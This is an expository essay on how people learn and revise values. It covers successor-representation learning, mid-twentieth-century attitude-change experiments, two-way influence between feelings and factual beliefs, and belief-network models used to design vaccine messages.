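A learner can build successor predictions in two ways. With *bootstrapping*, she uses the predictions she already has for the next state. Suppose that, after the links have swapped, she sees the lemon followed by the bridge. She already knows that the bridge leads to the kettle, so she moves her predictions for the lemon towards the kettle without seeing the kettle itself. With a learning rate of one half, her prediction of the violin falls from 0.81 to 0.405, her prediction of the kettle rises from 0 to 0.405, and the lemon's value drops from $8.10 to about $4.50. With *eligibility traces*, she keeps a fading record of recent states and links each new state to all of them. To link the lemon to the kettle this way, she would need to see the lemon, the bridge and the kettle in a row.

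*Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) looked for signs of both bootstrapping and traces in the reaction times of 535 people. Each person responded to 1,500 items whose order followed a hidden network, and people generally react faster to items they expect. The best model combined successor predictions with a simpler tendency to expect whatever had appeared recently, and this simpler tendency had the stronger effect. On a scale from 0 for pure bootstrapping to 1 for reliance on traces, the estimates for three types of network ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. In a separate comparison, people responded about 30 milliseconds faster when a trace could have linked two items, but showed no significant benefit when only bootstrapping could have linked them.

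This task had no rewards, so it measured what people expected, not what they valued. But if people form values from the same predictions, the result suggests that after a path change, a glimpse of the first step alone might do little to correct those values, and people might have to go through the whole new sequence from the start. Experimenters could check this by briefly showing people the lemon and the bridge after relearning and before the test.

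Where a learner has explored also affects how quickly it learns to reach a new reward. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) simulated learners that explored a maze before it contained any reward. Those whose explorations had ended where the reward was later placed learned to reach it faster than those that had wandered at random or ended elsewhere. Rats in earlier experiments had shown a similar advantage. If people store predictions like these, two people who know the same paths may respond differently to the same new opportunity because they used to go to different places.

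None of this explains how participants in the picture task adjusted to new links when they never saw the lemon again. Russek and colleagues describe two ways a learner could update successor predictions without returning to the start. She could recompute them from individual links when she has to choose, or replay old experiences in her mind beforehand. In replay, a participant who had just learned that the bridge led to the kettle might recall the lemon leading to the bridge and correct her predictions for the lemon. Recomputing would make her slower at the test, as participants in the picture task were. Replaying would require spare time before the test, but she could then choose quickly.

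People may also adjust how much they rely on stored predictions. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* (2025) used a new task to measure this reliance trial by trial, and found that people mix successor predictions with more detailed, step-by-step ones. Musial and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on step-by-step evaluation when their stored predictions are wrong. In the apartment experiment, participants got no feedback on their test choices, so they could not discover that their predictions were wrong.

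### Old memories instead of stored predictions

Giallanza and colleagues propose that people store memories of individual experiences instead of a table of links or a table of predictions. Their computer model keeps a memory of every picture it sees, together with the reward and a *context*, which is a fading blend of the earlier pictures. To value the lemon, the model retrieves a memory of what followed it, updates the context, retrieves another memory, and adds up the rewards. New memories do not replace old ones, so the model sometimes retrieves an outdated one, such as the violin paying $10 when it now pays $1. This would explain why people do not completely reverse their preferences even after a simple change in payment.

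The model has more difficulty with new links because of the context. During learning, the lemon appeared two steps before the violin and was still part of the context when the violin appeared. During relearning, the kettle followed the bridge without the lemon in the context. So when the model starts from the lemon and reaches the bridge, the context slightly favours the old memory of the violin.

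Over 58 simulated runs, the model scored 0.52 after the payments swapped, the same as the human average. After the links swapped, it scored 0.34, compared with 0.45 for people, so its gap between the two conditions was in the same direction as theirs but more than twice as large. The simulation covered the picture task but not the castle, so it doesn't show whether the model would struggle with the policy condition as people did there. In the apartments, participants made 24 learning trips and met each new link only three times, so old memories would greatly outnumber new ones. This might explain why people there adjusted so little to new links, but testing it would take a simulation.

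The memory account also suggests a different remedy. If old memories interfere with recalling the new link, a reminder of the relearning phase, such as a coloured border shown during relearning and at the test, should help people recall it. The same reminder should not help someone whose stored predictions for the lemon never changed.

### What these experiments changed

Neither the reward condition nor the path condition changed participants' end, because they wanted to collect as much reward as possible throughout. Even the violin was a means to $10. The changes affected which picture or room supplied the reward, so participants in both conditions were learning about a causal link. The link was the last step of the chain in the reward condition and an earlier step in the path condition. To change the end, the researchers would have had to make people stop wanting the money or the drinks,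 as experiments on habit do when they devalue an outcome.

The results still matter for anyone who infers values from choices. Someone may keep choosing the lemon after the links have swapped even though she doesn't like it and knows where the bridge now leads, because she hasn't put the two facts together. An observer could wrongly conclude that she likes lemons or hasn't heard that the bridge leads somewhere new. If the observer asked her only about the bridge, she would answer correctly, but the observer would still mispredict her choice.

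Participants also had to discover the new links for themselves. In the apartments, they were told to watch for occasional changes, but before relearning they heard only that a few weeks had passed. Outside the laboratory, people often learn about a link from someone else, as when the woman in the flu example reads that this year's vaccine does not match this year's flu. That statement connects the vaccine directly to the result she cares about, so she has no chain to put together. Even being told "the bridge now leads to the kettle" might prompt someone to think through the consequences in a way that watching the pictures does not. People may therefore adjust to new links much better than these results suggest when someone tells them about the change, as in experiments on attitudes.

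## Attitude experiments that altered an end or a belief about a means

Between 1956 and 1972, several American psychologists tried to change people's means-ends structures by arguing that an end was more important than people had thought, or that a policy would serve ends they already had. They then measured whether attitudes to the policy changed accordingly. One of them, Milton Rosenberg, also changed the attitude first and measured the effect on beliefs. *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change* (Hollen, 1972) reports the last of these experiments and describes most of the earlier ones.

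### Importance times instrumentality

In 1956 Rosenberg had people sort cards in two ways. They rated how important each of a set of values was to them as a source of satisfaction, and how far a policy would help or block each value. The policy was to allow Communists to address the public. His prediction of a person's attitude was:

attitude = the sum, over all the values, of importance × perceived instrumentality

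Suppose a woman is considering a ban on cars in her city. She rates how important each of her values is from 0 to 5, and how much the ban would hinder or advance that value (the ban's instrumentality) from −5 to +5.

| Value | Importance | How far the ban helps or hinders | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | 5 | +4 | +20 |
| Freedom to travel | 4 | −2 | −8 |
| Local prosperity | 2 | −1 | −2 |
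| Total | | | +10 |

She should be mildly in favour of the ban. Each product in Rosenberg's sum resembles the one in the formula for the value of a means, but the sum has no term like *r(o)* for how she feels about the ban in itself. The sum can also count a benefit twice. If she added "health" to the list and wanted clean air only for her health, the sum would still count clean air and health separately.

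Rosenberg found that attitudes became more favourable as the total rose. Importance and instrumentality each made a difference when he held the other constant. Martin Fishbein later used a similar sum to predict people's attitudes to Black Americans from the characteristics they believed Black Americans had and how they valued those characteristics. The sum correlated 0.80 with attitudes, compared with 0.47 for the valuations alone and 0.02 for the beliefs alone, which is good evidence for combining the two.

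A correlation between an attitude and a belief doesn't show which depends on the other, though. In a 1946 study of attitudes to the Soviet Union, people who approved of the country said that its citizens could worship as they pleased, and people who disapproved denied it. Both groups valued religious freedom. Someone might have approved of the country because she believed it allowed religious freedom, or she might have believed that because she already approved.

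### Changing beliefs about a means

In a study with 183 participants, Carlson (1956) tried to change beliefs about a means by giving people messages arguing that allowing Black families to move into white neighbourhoods would serve four values the recipients considered important. Three weeks later, the recipients thought the policy served these values better than they had thought before, and their attitudes to it were more favourable.

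Attitudes changed mainly among people with moderate views, and little at either extreme. Strong supporters had almost no room to move further up the scale, but strong opponents had the most room, so their small change needs another explanation. Their opposition may have rested on values the messages didn't address, or on a dislike of the policy unrelated to its consequences.

Attitudes also changed on five issues that the messages did not mention, such as whether Jewish or Mexican officers should command white soldiers. Someone who learned only that integrated housing serves certain values would have no new reason to change her mind about the army. Carlson expected attitudes to change most on the issues most similar to housing, but they did not. The messages probably changed something broader than a belief about housing, perhaps how people felt about segregation or about minorities in general.

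A 1960 study by DiVesta and Merwin is a harder test of the multiplication. People heard a panel discussion that presented teaching as a way to satisfy a need for achievement. They came to see teaching as more useful for this, and their attitudes to it as a career improved. But each person's need for achievement, multiplied by the change in her belief, had a correlation of only 0.26 with the change in her attitude. Measurements of change are noisier than single measurements, so we should expect some drop from figures like 0.80. Still, the product seems to describe existing attitudes much better than it predicts how far an attitude will move.

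Homant (1970), in *Values, Attitudes, and Perceived Instrumentality*, varied which value a message appealed to. If people multiply a value's importance by how much they think a policy serves it, linking the policy to a value they rank high should change their attitude more than linking it to one they rank low. In the first study, letters to 163 voters about a referendum on a graduated income tax had no detectable effect. In a second study, with 136 voters, the letters changed attitudes, but appeals to important and unimportant values worked equally well. The important value produced more change only in the laboratory, where 78 students read the message closely and answered immediately.

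Homant attributed the first failure to a confusingly worded ballot and to voters who barely read the letters. Inattention explains the second failure less well, since those letters had some effect. The voters' own explanations suggest another difficulty, which is that people may judge an issue by a value they don't rank near the top. In the first study, 21 supporters and 16 opponents of the tax gave fairness as their reason, but neither group ranked equality higher than others who had voted the same way.

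### Making an end more important

Milton Rokeach had people rank their values in his survey but didn't ask which values served which. Hollen, his doctoral student, asked about means as well. Students ranked 18 values, said how far they agreed with various proposals, and rated how much each would help or hinder "a world of beauty".

A week later, 176 of the participants read a 225-word message in which Rokeach regretted how low people ranked a world of beauty and argued that it deserved a higher rank. A control group of 143 read about child-rearing and student activism. The value's average rank rose from 11.77 to 8.43 among those who read Rokeach's message, and hardly moved in the control group, from 11.09 to 11.00.

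The message did not mention the proposals, but attitudes to some of them changed. The table shows how far the first group's attitudes moved on an agreement scale from −5 to +5, after subtracting the control group's change.

| Proposal | How far it helps a world of beauty | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit non-returnable bottles | 3.30 | +0.78 |
| Beautify highways | 3.18 | +0.56 |
| Ban cars from cities | 3.01 | +0.70 |
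| Limit families to two children | 1.91 | +0.28 |
| Abolish neon signs | 1.77 | +0.29 |
| Increase economic aid | 0.67 | +0.21 |
| Liberate women | 0.38 | +0.23 |
| Legalise marijuana | 0.15 | −0.12 |
| Fight communist aggression | −1.13 | −0.05 |
| Unrestricted hunting and fishing | −3.73 | −0.21 |
| Allow trash burning | −3.99 | −0.24 |

Only the first three changes were statistically significant, but Hollen reports a rank correlation of 0.94, across the eight helpful proposals, between how much a proposal served beauty and how much support it gained. A general shift in mood would not produce this ordering.

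The harmful proposals fit less well. Trash burning was rated more harmful to beauty than any other proposal was helpful, so it should have lost at least as much support as the bottle ban gained, but it lost less than a third as much. Hollen suggests that a tendency to agree with statements masked the effect. But the control group presumably had the same tendency, so subtracting its change should have removed most of the tendency's influence. Perhaps many students already opposed trash burning so strongly that their support could not fall much further.

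A month later, Hollen retested 39 students from the first group and 22 from the control group. The higher ranking of beauty had lasted. Support for several proposals had grown since the first test, which Hollen took as a sign of a delayed effect, but it had grown in the control group too. Relative to that group, the effect grew for highways, cars and neon signs and shrank for bottles and family size. With so few people, only the result for bottles was significant. These results suggest that the changes did not quickly vanish, but they don't show that the changes grew.

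Better evidence of delay comes from Rokeach's earlier experiments, which made people aware of conflicts within their values, such as ranking freedom high but equality low. According to Hollen, students immediately ranked equality higher, but their attitudes to matters such as school integration had not changed three weeks later. Tests taken 3 to 17 months afterwards did find changes in these attitudes. A change in an end may therefore take a long time to affect attitudes towards the means, even when people are aware of both.

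### Did the students do what was wanted?

Hollen's students had good reason to suspect what result the researchers wanted. The message introduced Rokeach as the author of the ranking scale they were using and expressed his disappointment at how people ranked beauty. The students then ranked it again. Psychologists call such cues *demand characteristics*. The questionnaires were anonymous, which may have reduced the pressure to comply.

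A dispute about a different method shows how researchers can check whether a result depends on participants guessing the purpose of the experiment. Earlier experimenters had reported that people came to like words paired with pleasant words and dislike words paired with unpleasant ones. Page (1969) found that the effect was closely related to whether participants had guessed the purpose, and concluded that it was an artefact. Zanna and colleagues (1970) then gave participants an elaborate cover story, had a second experimenter give a disguised test, and still found the effect. Rokeach had also used a different experimenter for his attitude tests, but Hollen did not separate the message from the test in this way.

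The treatment may also have changed more than an end. After the message, students answered five leading questions, which included statements that the environment in large cities was already harming people's health and that the problem would get worse without immediate action. A student who agreed might support a ban on cars for the sake of health rather than beauty, or might come to think such bans were more effective. Hollen measured perceived instrumentality only before the treatment, so the data cannot show whether those beliefs changed.

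Even the questions in the first session may have changed people's views. Hollen's control group, who read nothing about the environment, moved 0.76 points towards banning cars. *Structural Dynamics of Cognition* (Simon and Holyoak, 2002) describes William McGuire's finding that merely asking people for their beliefs on a complex issue can expose inconsistencies, which they then reduce.

### Conclusions that move too little

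McGuire's best-known studies, published in 1960, concerned chains of belief. He asked people how likely they thought various statements were. Among these he scattered sets of three that formed an argument, such as:

1. The city health authority will outlaw any recreation that is a serious health menace.
2. Pollution will make swimming at the local beaches a serious health menace.
3. The authority will outlaw swimming at the local beaches.

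Later, people read a message supporting only the second statement. They also came to believe the third more strongly, though the message didn't mention it. To do this, they had to combine a new fact with an old one, as in the picture task with the lemon and the bridge. But their belief in the third statement increased less than logic required.

Suppose a woman gives the first statement a probability of 0.8, and the message raises her probability for the second from 0.4 to 0.7. If the two are independent and nothing else would close the beaches, her probability for the conclusion should logically rise by 0.24, from 0.32 to 0.56. McGuire called the shortfall "cognitive inertia". Some of it may be sensible. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the authority will ban swimming even if the argument fails, the increase should be only 0.19. As Hollen points out, most beliefs rest on several others,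 so a change in one of those should only partly change the belief.

McGuire also asked how desirable each event would be, and found that people's beliefs depended partly on their wishes and partly on logic. The formula for the value of a means treats an outcome's worth and its probability as separate inputs, but they are not separate if wanting something makes it seem more likely.

Dillehay, Insko and Smith repeated McGuire's studies in 1966 with the same materials. They found the immediate effect on conclusions even among people who had not answered the questions beforehand, so the first round of questions had not caused it. A week later, the effect on the conclusions was gone. They also doubted that the effect depended much on logic, because McGuire had looked only at statements that followed logically, and people might have been just as ready to change their views on statements that merely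 seemed related.

### Changing the feeling first

In his 1960 experiments, Rosenberg reversed the usual procedure. He hypnotized people and told them that, after waking, they would feel the opposite of how they had felt about a policy. He then measured their beliefs about the policy's consequences, which he had not mentioned under hypnosis.

The beliefs changed to fit the new feeling. Suppose Rosenberg had hypnotised the woman in the car example, and her attitude had swung from +10 to −10. She could make her beliefs consistent with it by deciding that the ban would do nothing for clean air, which would remove the +20. Rosenberg saw people drop links like this one. He also saw them weaken or reverse links and add new ones, as the woman would if she began to worry about ambulances.

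She could also reach −10 by ceasing to care about clean air. Some of Rosenberg's participants did change how important their values were to them, but they changed their beliefs about consequences significantly more, so at least in these experiments, ends were harder to change than beliefs about means.

Hypnosis is a doubtful tool, however. It limits researchers to people who respond to it strongly, and these people may be unusually willing to go along with a suggestion. Anavi (1963), in *The influence of hypnosis on the recall of cognitively dissonant material*, cites evidence, some of it from Rosenberg, that people who are not susceptible to hypnosis can produce most of its effects if they are sufficiently motivated. This is a particular problem here because subjects could easily guess the expected answers. Anyone asked to play an opponent of a car ban would know to say that the ban would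 do more harm than good.

Anavi also describes a contrary finding by Martin Orne. Hypnotised people accepted inconsistencies in what they perceived without trying to explain them, while people who were not susceptible to hypnosis were visibly uneasy. If hypnosis makes people more tolerant of inconsistency, Rosenberg's participants should have felt less need to adjust their beliefs. But they answered after waking, when this tolerance may have worn off.

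Hypnosis might also unsettle people's answers in general. In 1968 Rokeach, Reyher and Wiseman used it to change beliefs ranging from a person's own name to how Elizabeth Taylor's beauty compared with another film star's. Other beliefs then changed by about the same amount, whichever kind of belief the researchers had altered. One would expect a change in a person's idea of who she is to affect other beliefs more than a change in her opinion of a film star. Rosenberg's results are less open to this objection because the beliefs in his experiment moved in a predictable direction.

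More recent work supports his first step. *Hypnotic Suggestions Can Induce Rapid Change in Implicit Attitudes* (Van Dessel and De Houwer, 2019) found that hypnotic suggestions changed both people's reported and automatic evaluations. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, and those people judged acts such as taking bribes more harshly when the description contained the word. Neither study shows that beliefs about consequences change as a result.

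### Why this threatens a one-way account

The formula derives the value of a means from ends and causal links. Carlson and Hollen found that changing people's ends or their beliefs about causal links changed how they valued the means. Rosenberg found that changing how people value the means can also alter the beliefs that are supposed to explain that value.

A man in the flu example might value vaccination at +10 apart from the injection, but hate injections so much that he values the needle itself at −12. The total is −2, so he refuses. If his dislike also leads him to believe that the vaccine cuts his risk only from 15% to 13%, he will sincerely say he refuses because the vaccine hardly works. Evidence that restored his original belief would still leave vaccination worth −2 to him, so a researcher who relied on his answer would wrongly conclude that such evidence should persuade him to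 get vaccinated.

High correlations like Rosenberg's and Fishbein's are therefore weaker evidence for the one-way account than they seem. If some people form attitudes from their beliefs and others adjust their beliefs to their attitudes, both groups will have attitudes that match the sum.

The two directions can also reinforce each other. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) had 64 people read short descriptions of fictitious people and rate how likeable they were. After participants thought about the person for 90 seconds, 52% of ratings had become more extreme, compared with 39% when they spent the time on unrelated questions. Tesser and Cowan proposed that thinking adds beliefs that agree with the initial feeling and strengthen it. However, when participants listed their thoughts, those who had been thinking about the person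 did not list more that agreed with the feeling, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

### Moral judgements and factual beliefs

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, tested the reverse direction without hypnosis. They asked people whether acts were right or wrong regardless of their consequences, and what those consequences would be. In the formula, the moral judgement belongs to *r(o)*, the act's own worth, and should not depend on the act's effects.

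The more people thought an act was wrong in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected from it. This held for invented dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to stop a runaway trolley from killing several, and for real issues such as capital punishment. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning*, a commentary on the studies, notes that the studies also covered stem cell research and that their findings fit other work on how ideology shapes belief.

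These correlations could arise if people mixed up the two questions and called an act wrong partly because they expected it to do harm. Liu and Ditto's last study deals with this better by having people read an essay that argued capital punishment was morally right or wrong but gave no information about its effects. The essays changed people's moral views and also their beliefs about the punishment's harms and benefits.

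Readers, like Rosenberg's participants, may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. They may also have inferred that a writer who calls executions barbaric probably doubts that they deter crime, and given that opinion some weight. Even so, the essays are a more natural influence than hypnosis, and the result is in the same direction as Rosenberg's.

Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, explain such results as a way of avoiding moral conflict. Someone who thinks the death penalty is wrong but also believes it saves lives faces a hard choice, which she no longer has to make if she decides it saves nobody. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What Is Right Is Right*, add that people who share a moral view reinforce each other's factual justifications for it. People may not regard letting morality shape their factual beliefs as a mistake. In three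 studies, *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* found that they treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence does not support, such as that a friend is innocent of a crime.

### Influence in both directions

Simon and Holyoak describe a kind of model that allows for influence in both directions. Each belief or evaluation is a point in a network, and the links between points work both ways. Points that fit together strengthen each other and weaken those that conflict with them until the network settles. They quote Rosenberg's 1968 image of attitudes as metal disks on a floor, joined by strings. Lifting any disk also raises the ones tied to it.

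In one set of experiments, students judged whether an investor had libelled a software company by posting a gloomy message about it online shortly before its share price collapsed. The two sides disagreed about six points, including whether the message had caused the collapse, what the investor's motive was, and whether the internet was more like a newspaper or a telephone system. Students had rated similar questions beforehand, separately and in unrelated settings. As they worked on the case, their answers shifted to support one another and the verdict, even though whether the message caused the collapse has no logical bearing on whether the internet resembles a telephone system. In some of the experiments, the shift appeared before students had given a verdict, so they were not just justifying a decision they had already made.

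A model with links in both directions can fit the results of Carlson, Hollen and Rosenberg, but this flexibility makes it harder to refute. To be informative, it has to predict how strong the links are in each direction. None of these studies compared the two directions in the same people on the same issue.

A researcher could do this with the car ban. Some participants would read evidence that the ban cleans the air, and others would read something that makes the ban more appealing but has no bearing on air quality, such as that a popular local figure designed it. Everyone would then rate the ban and estimate its effect on pollution, and they would be paid for accuracy to encourage them to report what they really believed. On the one-way account, the second group should like the ban more but not change their estimates. If their estimates rose as well, the size of the rise would show how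 much of their stated reasons came from their feelings about the ban. Researchers who fit belief networks to survey data face the same problem without an experiment, because people's answers at a single moment show which beliefs go together but not which would change the others.

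## Predicting changes in vaccination attitudes from a network of beliefs

In *Modeling and leveraging intuitive theories to improve vaccine attitudes* (2023), Powell, Weisman and Markman ran five surveys, with 3,196 people in total, about childhood vaccination against diseases such as measles, mumps and rubella (the MMR vaccine). From the answers they inferred a *belief network*, a graph with a point for each belief and arrows showing which beliefs probably influence which others. They used the network to predict how people would revise their beliefs after an educational message, and then tested the prediction. They also used it to design a new message and to explain how the 2019 measles outbreaks affected people's views.

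Vaccination is a means for most parents, and its value to them depends on many of the beliefs in the network, such as how well vaccines work and how bad the diseases are. With a network that predicts well, a researcher could tell in advance which changes in belief will affect how much parents value vaccination.

### How an algorithm finds the arrows

In *Articulating lay theories through graphical models*, Powell, Weisman and Markman (2018) described an early version of the network with 14 points. They asked 1,130 people online to rate four to six statements for each point, from strongly disagree (−3) to strongly agree (+3). One point was the intention to vaccinate one's children. The other 13 ranged from broad outlooks, such as a preference for natural things over artificial ones, to specific claims, such as that vaccines contain toxic additives.

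An algorithm first looked for pairs of beliefs that stay related when all the others are held constant. For example, people who distrust the medical profession might be less willing to vaccinate only because they think vaccines are dangerous. In that case, they would be just as willing as other people who think vaccines are equally dangerous, so the algorithm would draw no direct line between distrust and willingness. The researchers kept a line if the algorithm gave it a probability above 95%.

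A second algorithm turned the lines into arrows. It made one small change at a time, such as reversing an arrow, and kept the changes that made the network fit the answers better. It could not create loops, so if one belief influenced another, the second could not influence the first.

The researchers also sorted the points into worldviews, theories, claims and intentions, and allowed arrows to run only from a broader level to a more specific one or between points on the same level. They reasoned that general beliefs set people's expectations about particulars. Even with this rule, the data did not determine the direction of three arrows, so the researchers chose those directions arbitrarily.

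### A network of three beliefs

A small example shows how much the directions of the links in the network matter. Suppose a survey measures medical scepticism, the belief that vaccines are dangerous, and the intention to vaccinate. Scepticism correlates with perceived danger at 0.5, perceived danger with intention at −0.6, and scepticism with intention at −0.3. The last correlation is the product of the other two, so once a researcher knows how dangerous someone thinks vaccines are, also knowing how sceptical they are doesn't help predict their intention.

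To predict the effect of a message, he changes the belief it targets, ignores the arrows leading into that belief, and multiplies the strengths of the arrows along each path leading out of it. If several paths lead to the same point, he adds the results. The table shows the predicted change in intention, in standard deviations, when a message lowers a belief by one standard deviation.

| Arrows | Message lowers perceived danger | Message lowers scepticism |
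|---|---|---|
| Scepticism → danger → intention | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Scepticism ← danger → intention | +0.6 | 0 |
| Scepticism ← danger ← intention | 0 | 0 |

All three networks fit the survey equally well, because they imply the same three correlations. The survey could rule out a fourth network, in which arrows run from both scepticism and intention to danger, because the two would then be uncorrelated. An algorithm can use patterns like that one to work out the direction of some arrows but not others.

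The rule about levels allows the top row but not the bottom one, in which people decide against vaccination and then come to see vaccines as dangerous. Rosenberg's hypnotised participants did something like this when their beliefs about a policy shifted to match a new feeling about it. Powell and colleagues found that the rule made little difference to how well the network fit the data, and took this as a sign that their theory did not conflict with the data. The result is weak evidence that the arrows point the right way, since networks with opposite arrows can fit equally well.

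Even if the top row is right, a real message may change more beliefs than the calculation predicts. A woman who accepts that vaccines are safe might conclude that the doctors who told her so are more honest than she had thought. Her scepticism would then fall too, although no arrow leads from danger to scepticism. Measuring scepticism again after a message about safety would show whether people reason backwards like this.

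### From filling in answers to predicting change

Powell and colleagues built the 2018 network from 80% of their participants and tested it on the other 226 by predicting each person's score on one belief from their scores on the other 13. Across all beliefs, predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.825. This figure overstates the network's accuracy, because some beliefs are more popular than others, and pooling them counts those differences as successful prediction. The correlations for individual beliefs ranged from 0.30 to 0.90 and averaged just under 0.7. That is still good, but all three networks in the table would do equally well on such a test.

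The network was more informative about the belief that a baby's immune system has a limited capacity. The researchers had hoped to promote vaccination by correcting this belief, but were puzzled to find it almost unrelated to intention to vaccinate, with a correlation of −0.10. In the network, people who held the belief were more likely to think both that vaccines strain the immune system, which discourages vaccination, and that childhood diseases are severe, which encourages it. Correcting the belief might therefore have no effect on average.

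In the 2023 studies, the network accurately predicted how people revised their beliefs after educational messages, and a new message the researchers designed using it improved attitudes to vaccination. Weisman and Gibson (2025) report in *Modeling a network of beliefs surrounding parents’ endorsement of COVID vaccines* that perceived vaccine danger and disease severity strongly predicted support for vaccination and were effective targets for messages. The network also accounted for changes in belief that accompanied the 2019 outbreaks.

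These are better tests than filling in answers, but they don't confirm every arrow, because many different networks would predict that people favor a vaccine more when the disease seems worse. The outbreaks are weaker evidence than the messages because people weren't randomly assigned to experience them, and the news at the time could have affected several beliefs at once.

The messages followed an approach from *Theory-based explanation as intervention* (Weisman and Markman, 2017), in which researchers first look for gaps and errors in people's understanding of how something works, then write an explanation that repairs them. *Understanding intuitive theories of climate change* (Schotsch and Powell, 2022) gives an example from a study of hand-washing. Children who learned that germs are living things that thrive in the body and die on contact with soap could tell when they needed to wash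 their hands, even in situations the lesson had not covered and where a rule such as "wash your hands before meals" would not have helped.

### Two trials that seem to disagree

The network has to explain why correcting a false belief about vaccines sometimes makes no difference. In *Effective messages in vaccine promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to receive one of four messages or a control text about feeding birds. One message explained the lack of evidence that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The others described the diseases the vaccine prevents, showed pictures of sick children, or told the story of a ten-month-old with measles.

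The correction made parents less likely to believe that the vaccine causes autism. But no message made parents more willing to vaccinate, and the correction made those with the least favourable attitudes less willing. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, also reports that the story made parents more worried about side effects and that the pictures strengthened their belief in a link with autism.

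A year later, Horne, Powell and colleagues (2015), in *Countering antivaccination attitudes*, had more success. They began with a formula:

value of vaccinating = P(prevention) × P(illness) × value of staying healthy + P(side effect) × value of the side effect

Earlier campaigns had mostly tried to change beliefs about the side effects of vaccines. Horne and colleagues targeted beliefs about illness instead, reasoning that people resist evidence against what they already believe and that it is hard to prove the absence of a risk. They measured the attitudes of 315 people and the next day had each of them read about the dangers of the diseases, the lack of a link between vaccines and autism, or an unrelated scientific topic.

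Attitudes toward vaccination improved 0.41 standard deviations more among people who read about the diseases than in the control group. The gain was largest among the most sceptical third, at 0.79 standard deviations. The overall difference was probably between 0.06 and 0.29 points on a six-point scale. The correction about autism did not improve attitudes more than the control text.

The correction's failure in this trial doesn't show that the belief about autism is unimportant. Belief in the link with autism had a correlation of −0.70 with attitudes, but the correction reduced that belief only slightly. In a network, a message's effect on attitudes is the change it makes in the belief it targets, multiplied by the strength of the path from that belief to attitudes. Suppose one message changes perceived danger by 0.1 on a path with a strength of 0.6, and another changes perceived severity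 by 0.5 on a path with a strength of 0.3. The predicted effects are 0.06 and 0.15, so the second message has the larger effect despite its weaker path.

The result from Nyhan and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because if weakening the belief that vaccines cause autism makes parents more willing to vaccinate along one path, it can't also make them less willing along the same path. Perhaps the correction led some parents to think of their other objections, or the drop may have been due to chance. Horne and colleagues found no such backfire when they tested people immediately, and *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation* reports failing to replicate backfire effects, including ones that earlier researchers had attributed to frightening pictures.

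The two trials also got different results from similar materials. Horne and colleagues adapted their texts and pictures from those of Nyhan and colleagues, but their versions improved attitudes, while the originals failed to raise willingness to vaccinate. Horne and colleagues showed each person a story, pictures and warnings together, while Nyhan and colleagues tested their messages separately. Horne and colleagues also measured general attitudes, mostly among people without children, and did not retest them later. The two trials leave it unclear whether stressing the danger of a disease changes what parents do.

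The 2018 network also leaves out an interaction between the severity of a disease and the effectiveness of its vaccine. The formula multiplies the two, so a woman who thinks the vaccine is useless has no reason to want it more when measles comes to seem worse. The network adds their effects, so it predicts the same gain for her as for someone who trusts the vaccine. Suppose that making a disease seem twice as bad raises the value of a vaccine from 1 to 2, and that making the vaccine seem twice as effective does the same. Doing both raises the value to 3 if the effects add and to 4 if they multiply. Powell and colleagues suggested combining messages about severity and effectiveness, which under the formula should achieve more than their network predicts. They listed such interactions among possible improvements.

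### When an end has no trusted means

Outside medicine, economists found a similar gap between beliefs and support for policies. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) gave people customised information about income inequality in the United States, how top tax rates relate to economic growth, and the estate tax (a tax on what people leave when they die). About 4,000 people took part in the main experiments and 6,000 more in follow-ups.

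The information had large effects on people's views about inequality but only slightly changed which taxes and benefits they wanted. The exception was that support for the estate tax doubled when people learned how few estates pay it.

Someone who becomes more worried about inequality still has no reason to support a policy if she expects the government to waste the money, just as someone who becomes more worried about a disease has no reason to get a vaccine she thinks is useless. Kuziemko and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. Trust in government was low, and prompting people to think about the government's failings substantially reduced their support for benefit programmes. They also describe a disconnect between people's concern about social problems and the policies meant to address them.

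The fact about the estate tax works differently because it concerns the policy itself. Someone who opposed the tax because she thought her family would have to pay it lost that reason as soon as she learned the fact. Kuziemko and colleagues attribute the large effect to how badly people had misjudged the tax, so a similar correction should have less effect when people's beliefs are already nearly accurate.

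### COVID vaccines and climate change

Weisman and Gibson applied the method to COVID vaccines for children. In December 2024 they surveyed 1,524 American parents on 12 beliefs and on whether they would advise a friend to have a child vaccinated. Answers about advising a friend correlated at 0.61 with whether the parents' own children had ever had a COVID vaccine. With the beliefs again pooled, the network accounted for 70% of the variation in the answers of parents whose data the algorithm had not used.

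The researchers then simulated messages that moved each belief by the same amount in favour of vaccination. The most promising beliefs to target were about how effective COVID vaccines are and how they benefit the community. Beliefs about how severe COVID is for children played only a small part, unlike in the earlier findings on measles, so a campaign that worked for one vaccine may fail for another.

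These simulations have not yet been tested against real messages, and there are two reasons to be cautious about them. Some beliefs are harder to change than others, so changing each by the same amount may take very different amounts of effort. In addition, the data did not determine the direction of six of the network's 32 arrows, so the researchers chose those directions at random. One of the six connects effectiveness and community benefits. If it points from effectiveness to community benefits, the simulations predict that a message about effectiveness will change both beliefs. If it points the other way, they predict this of a message about community benefits. The random choice therefore partly determines which belief looks like the better target.

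Weisman and Gibson suspect that many parents don't clearly distinguish between the two beliefs. They also warn that the arrows in the network can represent different kinds of relation. A parent may recommend the vaccine because she thinks it protects the community, which is a causal relation. But if she calls COVID severe because she thinks it has long-term effects on children, she may only be applying the definition of "severe".

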